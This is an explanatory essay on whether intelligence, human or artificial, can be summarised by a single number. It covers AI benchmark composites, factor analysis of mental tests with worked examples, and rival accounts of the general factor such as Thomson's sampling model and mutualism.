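# Whether general intelligence can be summarised by a single number

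## What it would mean to put intelligence on one scale

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of mental task, not just one. Psychologists have tried for more than a century to express it in people as a single number, the best known being the IQ score. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar by giving a system many tests and condensing the results into one number, called a scalar summary. Forecasters plot that number over time and describe AI capability as a single rising quantity.

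When two systems are placed on a single scale, which one ranks higher can depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose system A solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems but correctly answers only 20% of a set of questions about photographs, while system B scores 30% on the mathematics and 60% on the photographs. A simple average puts A ahead, 55 to 45, but counting the photograph score twice puts B ahead, 50 to 43.

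Real systems also differ in this way, though more mildly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a single capability number for each of 179 trained AI systems, or models, and then looked for tests where that number predicted scores poorly. On a coding test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The method assumes that one number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", as the paper acknowledges. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the assumption anyway, mainly because it is simple and they wanted to see whether the results would be informative.

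### Why forecasters want a single axis

Researchers mostly measure AI systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. AI systems improve so quickly that these tasks soon become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

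Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked 60 benchmarks for language models. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that measurement error alone might produce. By this test, nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. If a saturated benchmark was a valid test, the researchers point out, then its saturation means that AI systems can now do the task. But it can no longer be used to measure differences between the best models.

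Each benchmark also measures only a limited range of ability. In Epoch's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K could register little of the improvement between the two models because GPT-4 was already near the maximum score, while OTIS Mock AIME would have been useless for comparing GPT-4 with weaker models. Putting models from 2020 to today on one scale therefore requires linking several benchmarks.

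Many scores are also missing. Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full set would have 6,802, so about four in five were missing, even after they had dropped the models with the fewest results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can't be compared directly.

A common scale would fix both problems and support claims that separate tests cannot, such as who is ahead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count requires a single ordering, which comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch fits to AI models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. A common scale would also help people measure the pace of progress. Some researchers expect progress to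 speed up sharply as AI systems take over AI research, and a speed-up is hard to see on tests that each last two years. Forecasts that AI will reach some level by 2030, and rules that apply once a system passes some level, also need a scale on which to define that level.

The usual way to get such an axis is to combine several scores under a stated rule, which produces a composite. The two averages for systems A and B were composites with different rules. Another is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took the lead on the index by three points, but came second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three of the evaluations.

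### Four claims in one sentence

"Intelligence is one quantity" sounds like a single claim that is either right or wrong. It runs together at least four:

1. Order: of any two systems, one ranks above the other, or they tie.
2. Common movement: systems that are better at one task tend to be better at the others.
3. Common cause: one underlying thing in the systems produces this pattern.
4. Equal steps: a gain of ten points is the same amount of gain anywhere on the scale.

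Someone can accept any claim on this list and still reject the next. In much of the argument about AI capability, one person defends the claim about order while another attacks the claim about a common cause.

Order is the cheapest, because any rule for combining scores produces one. Capital as Power's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2021) imagines a friend who boasts of reaching the top percentile on a "general performance test". The natural reply is to ask what the friend performed. Painting? Mathematics? A video game? Somebody picked some tasks, measured performance on them and added up the results, and with other tasks the friend might have come out average. Adding a system C to the earlier pair shows how little a ranking requires:

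| System | Mathematics | Images | Plain average | Average with images counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 43 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

Each average puts the three systems in a clear order, even though the systems that are better at mathematics are worse with images. The two averages give opposite orders.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Height and shoe size have a positive correlation because taller people tend to have bigger feet. A correlation of zero means the two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship. In the table, the correlation is exactly −1 because every 30 points lost in mathematics come with 20 gained on images.

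Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The mathematics scores have a mean of 60 and lie 30, 0 and 30 points away from it, so their variance is (900 + 0 + 900) / 3 = 600. The image scores are closer together and have a variance of about 267. Statisticians say that one number "accounts for" some share of the variance in a set of tests when knowing that number for each system would let them reconstruct that share of the spread.

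Scores can fit on one dimension without that dimension measuring intelligence. In the table, a single number accounts for all of the variance, because a system's position on the line from A to B determines both of its scores. But that line runs from "good at mathematics" to "good at images", and nobody would call it intelligence. The correlations also have to be positive, so that a higher position means better performance on everything. When they are strongly positive, one system will often beat another on every test, and the choice of weights then doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher. This is the defensible version of the order claim, and it depends on scores rising and falling together.

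### Moving together without a common cause

Even if the correlations are positive, that would not establish that the systems contain more or less of some single thing. Among people the pattern is well established, and many psychologists attribute it to an unidentified property of the mind that they call g, for general factor. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan disputes this explanation. In his view, the tests are snapshots of what a culture values and teaches at the time.

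The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the same article: "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks that abilities can be in tension, which bears on whether they rise and fall together. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If trade-offs like that dominated, the correlations between abilities would be weak or negative. Even then, somebody could still rank test-takers by their total scores.

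For AI systems, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws the distinction with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers improve each one separately because customers want models that can do many things. Scores rise together in both worlds, so the benchmark data look roughly the same.

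The history of AI has examples that resemble both the deep world and the contingent one. AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained simply to predict the next word in large amounts of fairly unfiltered web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Even the contingent world has a common cause of sorts in companies' budgets and plans, but it lies outside the machines. The difference matters for forecasting because in the deep world, progress on tasks that developers care about brings progress on tasks they have ignored. In the contingent world, somebody has to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress depends on continued funding.

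The choice of systems can also raise correlations. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that spans many years will show higher correlations than a set of current rivals. The same two tests can therefore correlate differently in different groups of systems.

### Equal steps, and three kinds of scale

Two measures can share a common cause and still give different scales. Temperature makes both mercury and alcohol expand, but neither liquid expands in perfect proportion to it. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer are each marked off in equal lengths, both will show the same room as the warmer of two, but they will differ slightly on how much warmer it is. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this example and argues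 that AI measurement has the same problem in a much worse form.

The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning, so the numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. Race placings are ordinal because they show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much.

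On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences have meaning too. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. Ratios change in the conversion because each scale puts its zero at a different convenient place. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful as well. Kelvin is Celsius with the zero moved to absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so a room at 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than one at 10°C, not twice as hot.

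As a count of correct answers, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale, so 20% is twice 10%. But the score can't be read the same way as a measure of ability. In the Forum essay's example, somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than somebody who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The value of each extra point also depends on the job. The last fraction of a percent may be nearly all that matters for an autopilot, while the first few percent might matter more than all the rest for making scientific breakthroughs.

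Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and that is probably about right. People can often roughly judge the size of gaps without a unit. The essay compares intelligence to democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

This matters for composites because averages assume equal steps. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that its steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban them, since they often lead to useful results. (Statisticians still argue about how strictly to apply his categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them to guide the design of statistical software.) The table of three systems shows how much a ranking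 can depend on the size of the steps. Replacing every score with its logarithm compresses the high end of the scale but keeps the order on each test. Averaging the logarithms ranks systems by the product of their scores, which is 1,800 for both A and B and 2,400 for C. System C, which was in the middle under both earlier averages, now comes first, and the other two tie.

Forecasts need a scale that does more than rank models. The claim that progress is speeding up compares the sizes of gains, so it requires an interval scale, and "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. Epoch AI claims that the ECI has equal steps, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although Epoch adds that other things people care about need not grow in proportion. The Forum essay replies that such intervals come from assumptions in the statistical model. It points out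 that AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on the index but looks exponential when measured by the length of task that AI systems can complete. In its view, these are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched. Both sides could agree on the ranking of every model and still disagree about whether AI is accelerating.

A scale can also have equal steps when the things it measures share no common cause. A supermarket bill has a true zero and a meaningful unit, though no hidden quantity determines the prices of both bread and soap. People who defend a single number for AI therefore usually compare it to gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period. GDP combines unlike things into one total that economists find useful without supposing that one underlying substance produces it. However, GDP relies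 on market prices to determine how many haircuts are worth a tonne of steel, and the comparison depends on whether anything can similarly weight skill at mathematics against skill with photographs.

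## How a general factor is calculated from test scores

The idea of a general factor dates from 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys' results at a small preparatory school with their ability to tell musical notes apart. He had their standing in four school subjects, a measure of their musical talent, and the results of a hearing test in which they wrote down which of two notes was higher. All the correlations were positive:

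| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. The school had only 37 boys, so the exact figures are uncertain, but later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests.

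Spearman also noticed that the numbers nearly always get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom. He concluded that each activity depends, to a different degree, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their correlations with that factor. Each of the other tests will then correlate most highly with Classics, which has the strongest correlation with the factor.

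### From scores to a component

The modern calculation first puts all the tests in the same units by subtracting each test's mean from its scores and dividing by the test's standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The mathematics scores of systems A, C and B in the earlier table were 90, 60 and 30, with a standard deviation of about 24.5, so they become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. The correlations form a correlation matrix, a square grid with a row and a column for each test. It has 1s on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

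The next step is to find a weight for each test. Multiplying each person's standardised scores by these weights and adding the results gives that person a single total. The first principal component is the total with the largest variance across people. Scaling up all the weights would always increase the variance, so their squares must add up to 1. The weights that produce the first principal component are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, which means that multiplying the matrix by them gives the same weights, all scaled by one number. That number is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the total.

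Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at 0.4. Because the correlations are all the same, the tests should have equal weights, provisionally 1 each. Every row of the correlation matrix contains a single 1 and four 0.4s, so multiplying it by the weights gives 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. Since the result is the same for every row, equal weights are an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 2.6. For k tests that all correlate at r, the eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r.

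Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the five have a total variance of 5. The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.6, so it accounts for 2.6 / 5, or 52%, of the total. The other four components have eigenvalues of 0.6 each and account for the rest.

A test's loading is its correlation with the component and equals the test's weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. Here each weight is 0.447 after rescaling, so each loading is 0.447 × 1.61 = 0.72. Squaring the loading gives 0.52 again, which is the share of each test's variance that the component accounts for.

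That 52% is less impressive than it sounds. Even if the five tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 20% of the variance, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. The share also depends on the number of tests, and falls to 43% for twenty tests that also correlate at 0.4.

For Spearman's table, the largest eigenvalue is 4.10 out of 6, or 68% of the variance. The loadings are 0.94 for Classics, 0.89 for French, 0.84 for English, 0.80 for mathematics, 0.74 for pitch and 0.72 for music. Classics therefore counts about 30% more than music in a boy's total. It gets a larger weight because it correlates more strongly with the other subjects, not because anyone judged it more important. However, someone had to choose which six activities to include, because the calculation cannot determine that.

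A dimension that accounts for a large share of the variance isn't necessarily a *general* factor either, because a general factor needs positive loadings on every test. The single dimension that accounted for all of the variance among systems A, B and C has a loading of +1 on one test and −1 on the other.

### Principal components and factor analysis

Factors and components come from different methods, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Principal component analysis summarises all the variation in the scores, including measurement error and whatever is specific to one test. Factor analysis is designed to reproduce only what the tests share. It treats each score as a loading times a hidden factor, plus a remainder unique to that test.

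In the five-test example, the loadings of any two tests must multiply to their correlation of 0.4. Each loading is therefore the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63, and the factor accounts for 40% of the variance, compared with 52% for the component. Both figures come from the same correlations, so a share of variance means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

Factor analysis can also test the theory that tests share only one factor. If they do, their scores should be uncorrelated once that factor is taken into account. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that Spearman's early data came close to this pattern, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not, and that hardly anyone still defends Spearman's theory in its original form.

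### Several abilities or one

The best-known rival to Spearman's theory came from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who claimed in 1938 to have measured seven independent abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Spearman and Hans Eysenck soon showed that the seven correlated with one another and that the data were compatible with a general factor. Thurstone later accepted that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi.

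Both sides could find support in the same scores, as a small example shows. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, while each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. The first component is a general dimension that weights all four tests equally. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2, or 55% of the variance. The second component contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones, so it reflects which kind of ability a person is better at. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, or 25% of the variance.

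But a factor analyst could describe the same correlations with one verbal factor and one spatial factor. Turning the factors in this way is called rotation, and it doesn't change how well they fit the correlations. The two new factors are themselves correlated, so general ability is still present. Their correlation equals the correlation between tests of different kinds divided by the typical correlation between tests of the same kind, which is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

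Spearman had used this method in 1904. Two Latin exercises correlated with each other at 0.66, two French exercises correlated at 0.71, and the Latin exercises correlated with the French ones at an average of 0.59. He divided 0.59 by the square root of 0.66 × 0.71 and got 0.86. For very different activities he usually got about 1, which he took to mean that they shared a single function. Because the result for Latin and French was lower, he had to admit that each language also involved something specific to it.

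In 1993 the American psychologist John B. Carroll published a reanalysis of hundreds of earlier studies, from which he built a three-level hierarchy that includes both kinds of factor. The bottom level contains narrow skills. The middle level contains eight broad abilities, which Gottfredson's *g Theory* lists as fluid ability (roughly, reasoning about new problems), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge), memory, retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and two kinds of speed. The top level is g, which accounts for the correlations among the eight.

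Gottfredson, a strong defender of g, describes each broad ability as basically g plus something specific to its domain. Thurstone might have emphasised the specific part. Carroll's hierarchy is compatible with either emphasis, and under it two people with the same g can have quite different profiles of abilities.

### How large the human factor is

The first component usually accounts for about 40% to 60% of the variance in batteries of human mental tests. Factor analysis tends to give lower estimates, and Shalizi puts the typical figure at around a third.

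Part of the disagreement over how much variance g explains is about whether to divide by the variance the tests share or by their total variance. When Carroll reanalysed the 29 tests of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, g accounted for 59% of the shared variance. Its percentage of the total variance would be lower, because the total also includes variance specific to each test.

Psychologists had already shown that different ways of extracting g from one set of tests give people nearly the same scores, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.999 in one analysis. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) point out in *Just one g* that this follows from a 1938 theorem, which shows that when many scores are positively correlated, almost any two sets of positive weights will produce nearly the same ranking. A harder test is whether different sets of tests lead to the same factor.

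Johnson and colleagues compared three test batteries built by separate groups of researchers. They gave 42 tests over about a week to 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their family members. For each battery, they fitted a hierarchy with three to five broad factors and a general factor, g, at the top. The three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

This result contradicted a prediction by the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had argued against general intelligence largely because they expected the top factor to vary from one test battery to another, according to Johnson and Bouchard (2005). *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports the same result in a second sample, using five batteries.

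The near-perfect correlations are between factors in a statistical model, which removes measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. People's actual scores agree less well: *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives about 0.8 as the typical correlation between total scores on different IQ tests, so someone's IQ still depends somewhat on which test they take. The three batteries differed, but psychologists designed them all to cover a wide range of abilities, and three narrow batteries might not have agreed.

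In Johnson and colleagues' data, the tests' loadings on g run from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. The average of the 42 squared loadings is 0.38, so g accounts for 38% of the variance in the scores. The researchers warn against treating the remaining 62% as noise, since different batteries could measure much of it reliably too. A model with no broad factors, only a g for each battery, fitted the data much worse.

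### What the number predicts

Outside mental tests, a general factor predicts school results best. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes a large British study in which Deary and colleagues measured g in children at age 11 and compared it with their results in 25 school examinations about five years later. Differences in g accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics results, a correlation of 0.77, but only about 18% in art and design. Once g was taken into account, verbal ability explained an average of only 2.2% more of the differences in results.

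Duckworth, Quinn and Tsukayama argue that report-card grades depend more on self-control than on intelligence, because self-control helps students study, finish homework and behave in class. They argue that the reverse is true of standardised achievement tests. Two studies that followed middle-school students over time supported this. Strenze (2007) pooled many long-running studies and found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of later education, occupation and income, though not overwhelmingly better than parents' social status or school grades.

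Researchers disagree about how strongly general cognitive ability is linked to job performance. For years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. A re-estimate in 2022 cut it to 0.31. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) looked only at studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. They found a raw correlation of 0.16, which rose to 0.22 after statistical corrections. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that ability accounts for, which is 26% using the 1998 figure and about 5% using the corrected 2023 figure.

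Much of the argument is about those corrections. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, their scores will be similar, and the correlation between score and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. This effect is called range restriction, and Schmidt and Hunter made a large adjustment for it. Sackett and colleagues think the adjustment was mostly unjustified, because the workers in these studies had rarely been hired on the basis of such tests. Their critics reply that employers have long selected for ability in some way, and that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance.

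Even at the middle figure of 0.31, from the 2022 re-estimate, cognitive ability predicted job performance less well than tests of job knowledge (0.40) and samples of actual work (0.33), according to HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*. The differences are small, but they suggest that a single general score can't be assumed to be the best predictor for a particular job.

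The better argument for a single number is that narrower *ability* tests often add little predictive power. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites studies of US Air Force personnel in which g was the best predictor in every specialty, and ability tests tailored to the specialty barely improved on it. This may not hold for people with very high scores.

### Does the mathematics guarantee the result?

Shalizi's central objection is that this calculation always finds a general factor when every correlation between tests is positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which covers matrices with only positive entries, guarantees a dominant factor with all-positive loadings in that case.

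When all the tests correlate positively, the weighted total with the largest variance must have weights of the same sign. The variance of a weighted total is a sum of terms, each the product of two weights and the correlation between their tests. If one weight is positive and the other negative, their term is negative and lowers the variance. Making every weight positive without changing its size makes all such terms positive, which raises the variance. A similar theorem guarantees a single factor at the top of a hierarchy like Carroll's.

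The theorem doesn't determine how much of the variance the factor will account for, so Shalizi ran simulations. He filled correlation matrices for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, discarding any that were mathematically impossible. Over a thousand runs, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations between 0 and 0.5, it accounted for 29%. These figures from random correlations are close to those that psychologists report for real tests.

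He also suspected that the positive correlations resulted partly from how tests are selected. Psychologists judge a new intelligence test by whether it correlates with the old ones, so tests that don't may never come into use. In the first random example from his simulation, the factor accounted for 56% of the variance, and dropping the one test that fitted badly raised this to 68%.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* accepts the theorem but disputes the suspicion that test-makers produce the correlations. If they did, those who didn't believe in g should have produced uncorrelated tests, and they didn't. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery gave g no role and wanted users to interpret nine separate abilities. Yet all the correlations among its 29 tests were positive, from 0.05 to 0.73, and in Carroll's reanalysis most of the tests loaded more on g than on the abilities they were supposed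 to measure. The Cognitive Assessment System was also built on a theory that rejects g, but it turned out to measure g well.

The psychologist J. P. Guilford came closest to a counterexample. He believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, and in 1964 he reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose abilities vary less than other people's. A later reanalysis that corrected for this and similar problems found that all the correlations were positive. A narrower range of ability can greatly weaken a correlation. In Shalizi's own simulated data, the correlation between two tests fell from 0.24 to 0.02 when only people who scored above 120 on one of them were included.

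The 42 tests that Johnson and colleagues used are probably the best evidence against Shalizi's suspicion. All 861 pairs of tests correlate positively, and no test-maker could have arranged that, because many of the pairs combine tests from different batteries.

So Shalizi is right that finding a general factor adds nothing to finding that the tests correlate positively. If the factor accounts for a large share of the variance, that mostly restates how strong the correlations are. But the correlations could have been zero or negative, and among people they almost never are. The reply establishes that the positive correlations are a fact about people, at least for tasks that psychologists count as mental. It is less informative about which tasks count as mental, since it dismisses athletic and dancing ability as having too little intellectual content.

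The theorem guarantees that each battery has a top factor, but it does not guarantee that the top factors of the three batteries coincide, as they did.

Neither the correlations nor the agreement shows what causes them. Shalizi reports that a model with thousands of independent abilities, first proposed by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, can also produce a convincing general factor. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* argues that the model fits other evidence poorly, but accepts that the correlations alone fit both accounts equally well.

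## Whether the general factor is a cause or only a summary

A general factor might be something in people's brains that raises or lowers all their test scores, or it might only be a total calculated from those scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference by comparing a set of thermometers with an economic index.

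Suppose somebody reads several thermometers in many different places. The readings will correlate, and factor analysis will find a single factor, which is temperature. Temperature exists whether or not anybody measures it, and it causes the readings. Psychologists call this a reflective model, because the scores reflect a hidden quantity.

An economic index also rises and falls with the performance of many companies, but it is a result of their performance and doesn't cause it. This is a formative model, in which the scores determine the number.

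The two models differ in how a change in one quantity affects the others. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, while holding a match under one thermometer raises only that thermometer's reading. The only way to raise an index is to raise the figures that go into it, so it has no equivalent of heating the room.

The choice of ingredients also matters more for an index than for a set of thermometers, which still measures the same thing when one good thermometer replaces another. Replacing the companies in an index produces a different index. Somebody also has to choose the weights. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupational prestige. Researchers who pick the weights that best predict life expectancy may get a different measure from those who want to predict happiness,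 though both groups would call it socioeconomic status.

A total can also hide differences that matter. Total cholesterol includes HDL and LDL, which have different effects on heart disease, so a doctor can't tell from a change in the total how a patient's risk will change. The paper proposes building each total for a stated purpose and accepting that other purposes will need different weights.

Statistics alone can't determine whether the general factor is a cause of test scores or only a summary of them. A principal component is a summary by construction, and factor analysis can fit scores that have no common cause. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen.

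### A single cause

Those who think that g is a cause disagree about what kind of cause it is. It could be a general ability that people use for every mental task. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, rejected this idea and thought instead that g reflected a property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed. A computer's clock speed similarly affects every program without being a program itself.

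Kovacs and Conway (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory* that brain injuries count against a general ability. Some injuries damage spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, while others do the reverse. If people used the same ability for vocabulary tests and for rotating shapes in their heads, an injury shouldn't be able to ruin only one of them. A defender of g can reply that the injury damaged a specific ability and left the general one alone. Kovacs and Conway find this hard to accept because so many abilities can be damaged separately that little seems left for a general one to do. The injuries are much weaker evidence against Jensen's version of g, since a brain that is slow overall can also have damage to one part.

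Nobody has found the property that Jensen's version depends on. The condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions, is a promising candidate, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only about 10% of the variance in g. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from. Perhaps g has several causes that each explain a small part of it, but then it would again be a total, this time of properties of the brain.

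### Many small parts

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed the model of independent abilities that Shalizi later cited. He supposed that the mind has a large pool of independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a separate coin flip decides whether a person has each one, so having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Each test draws on a random 400 of them, or 40%, and a person's score is how many of those 400 they have. Two tests will share about 160 elements, because about 40% of the first test's 400 will also be in the second. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is about 160 / 400 = 0.4.

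Five such tests would correlate with one another at about 0.4. The first principal component would then account for 52% of the variance, as calculated earlier, even though there is no general ability in this example.

Thomson's model also reproduces the pattern that convinced Spearman. If one test draws on 64% of the elements and another on 25%, their correlation is the square root of 0.64 × 0.25, or 0.4. This equals 0.8 × 0.5, so each test behaves as if its loading on a common factor were the square root of its share of the elements.

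In this example, the general factor corresponds to the total number of elements a person has. When every test draws on 40% of the elements, each test correlates at 0.63 with that total, which is also the loading that factor analysis gives. The total is a true fact about a person and predicts their scores, but it has no effect beyond those of the separate elements. Several broad test batteries would also find nearly the same factor, because each would be estimating the same total. Thomson would therefore also have expected the agreement that Johnson and colleagues found between three batteries.

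In *The Fundamental Intuition*, part of a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a similar argument with just two unrelated abilities. If every test uses some of both, all the tests will correlate positively, even though it takes two dimensions to describe them. He compares g to longitude, which is useful for finding places on a map but isn't a line on the seabed. However, his example depends on each test using both abilities. A test that used only one would have no correlation with a test that used only the other, and such uncorrelated pairs are very rare in people's test results.

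This is less of a problem for Thomson than it sounds, because van der Maas and colleagues think it is probably impossible to make a test that measures only one thing. The sampling model predicts that the correlations would disappear if somebody did make such tests.

Jensen and Hans Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. They argued that repeating digits forwards and backwards are clearly related tasks, yet scores on the two often correlate only modestly. They added that brain damage can impair one ability and leave the rest intact, whereas damage to a shared pool should affect many abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind all these claims is solid.

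### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's elements never affect one another. In the mutualism model, which van der Maas proposed with other colleagues in 2006, they do. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, while a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. The model adapts an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit from each other:

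dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of one ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level that the ability would reach without help from the others. It depends on the person's genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, j, helps this one. The symbol Σⱼ means adding up the help from all the other abilities.

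The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ. The second part adds the help. Growth stops when the two parts add up to zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability levels off at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability. Suppose a child's vocabulary and reasoning each have a limit of 10, and each adds 0.2 times its level to the other. Both level off at 12.5. If a second child differs only in having a vocabulary limit of 15, vocabulary levels off at 17.7 and reasoning at 13.5. The second child reasons better than the first only because of a better vocabulary.

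The model assumes that the limits on a person's different abilities are unrelated, but the abilities still become correlated as they develop. With five abilities that all help one another equally, an interaction strength of about 0.116 produces correlations of 0.4 and the same 52% component as before. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions and a single factor with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of scores.

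Such weak interactions would be hard to notice in daily life. In the five-ability example, raising one ability by 10 points would raise each of the others by only about 1.8. This small effect makes the model more plausible, because training in one skill usually does little for unrelated skills.

Growth over time can help to distinguish mutualism from its rivals in a way that correlations alone cannot. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a g model or "investment" theory, in which people use reasoning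 to acquire knowledge but knowledge does not improve reasoning in return.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also ran simulations to check whether their method was biased towards mutualism, and found that if a rival model had been true, data like theirs would almost always have favoured it. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports a further replication between ages 7 and 13, using a different reasoning test and including children with language disorders.

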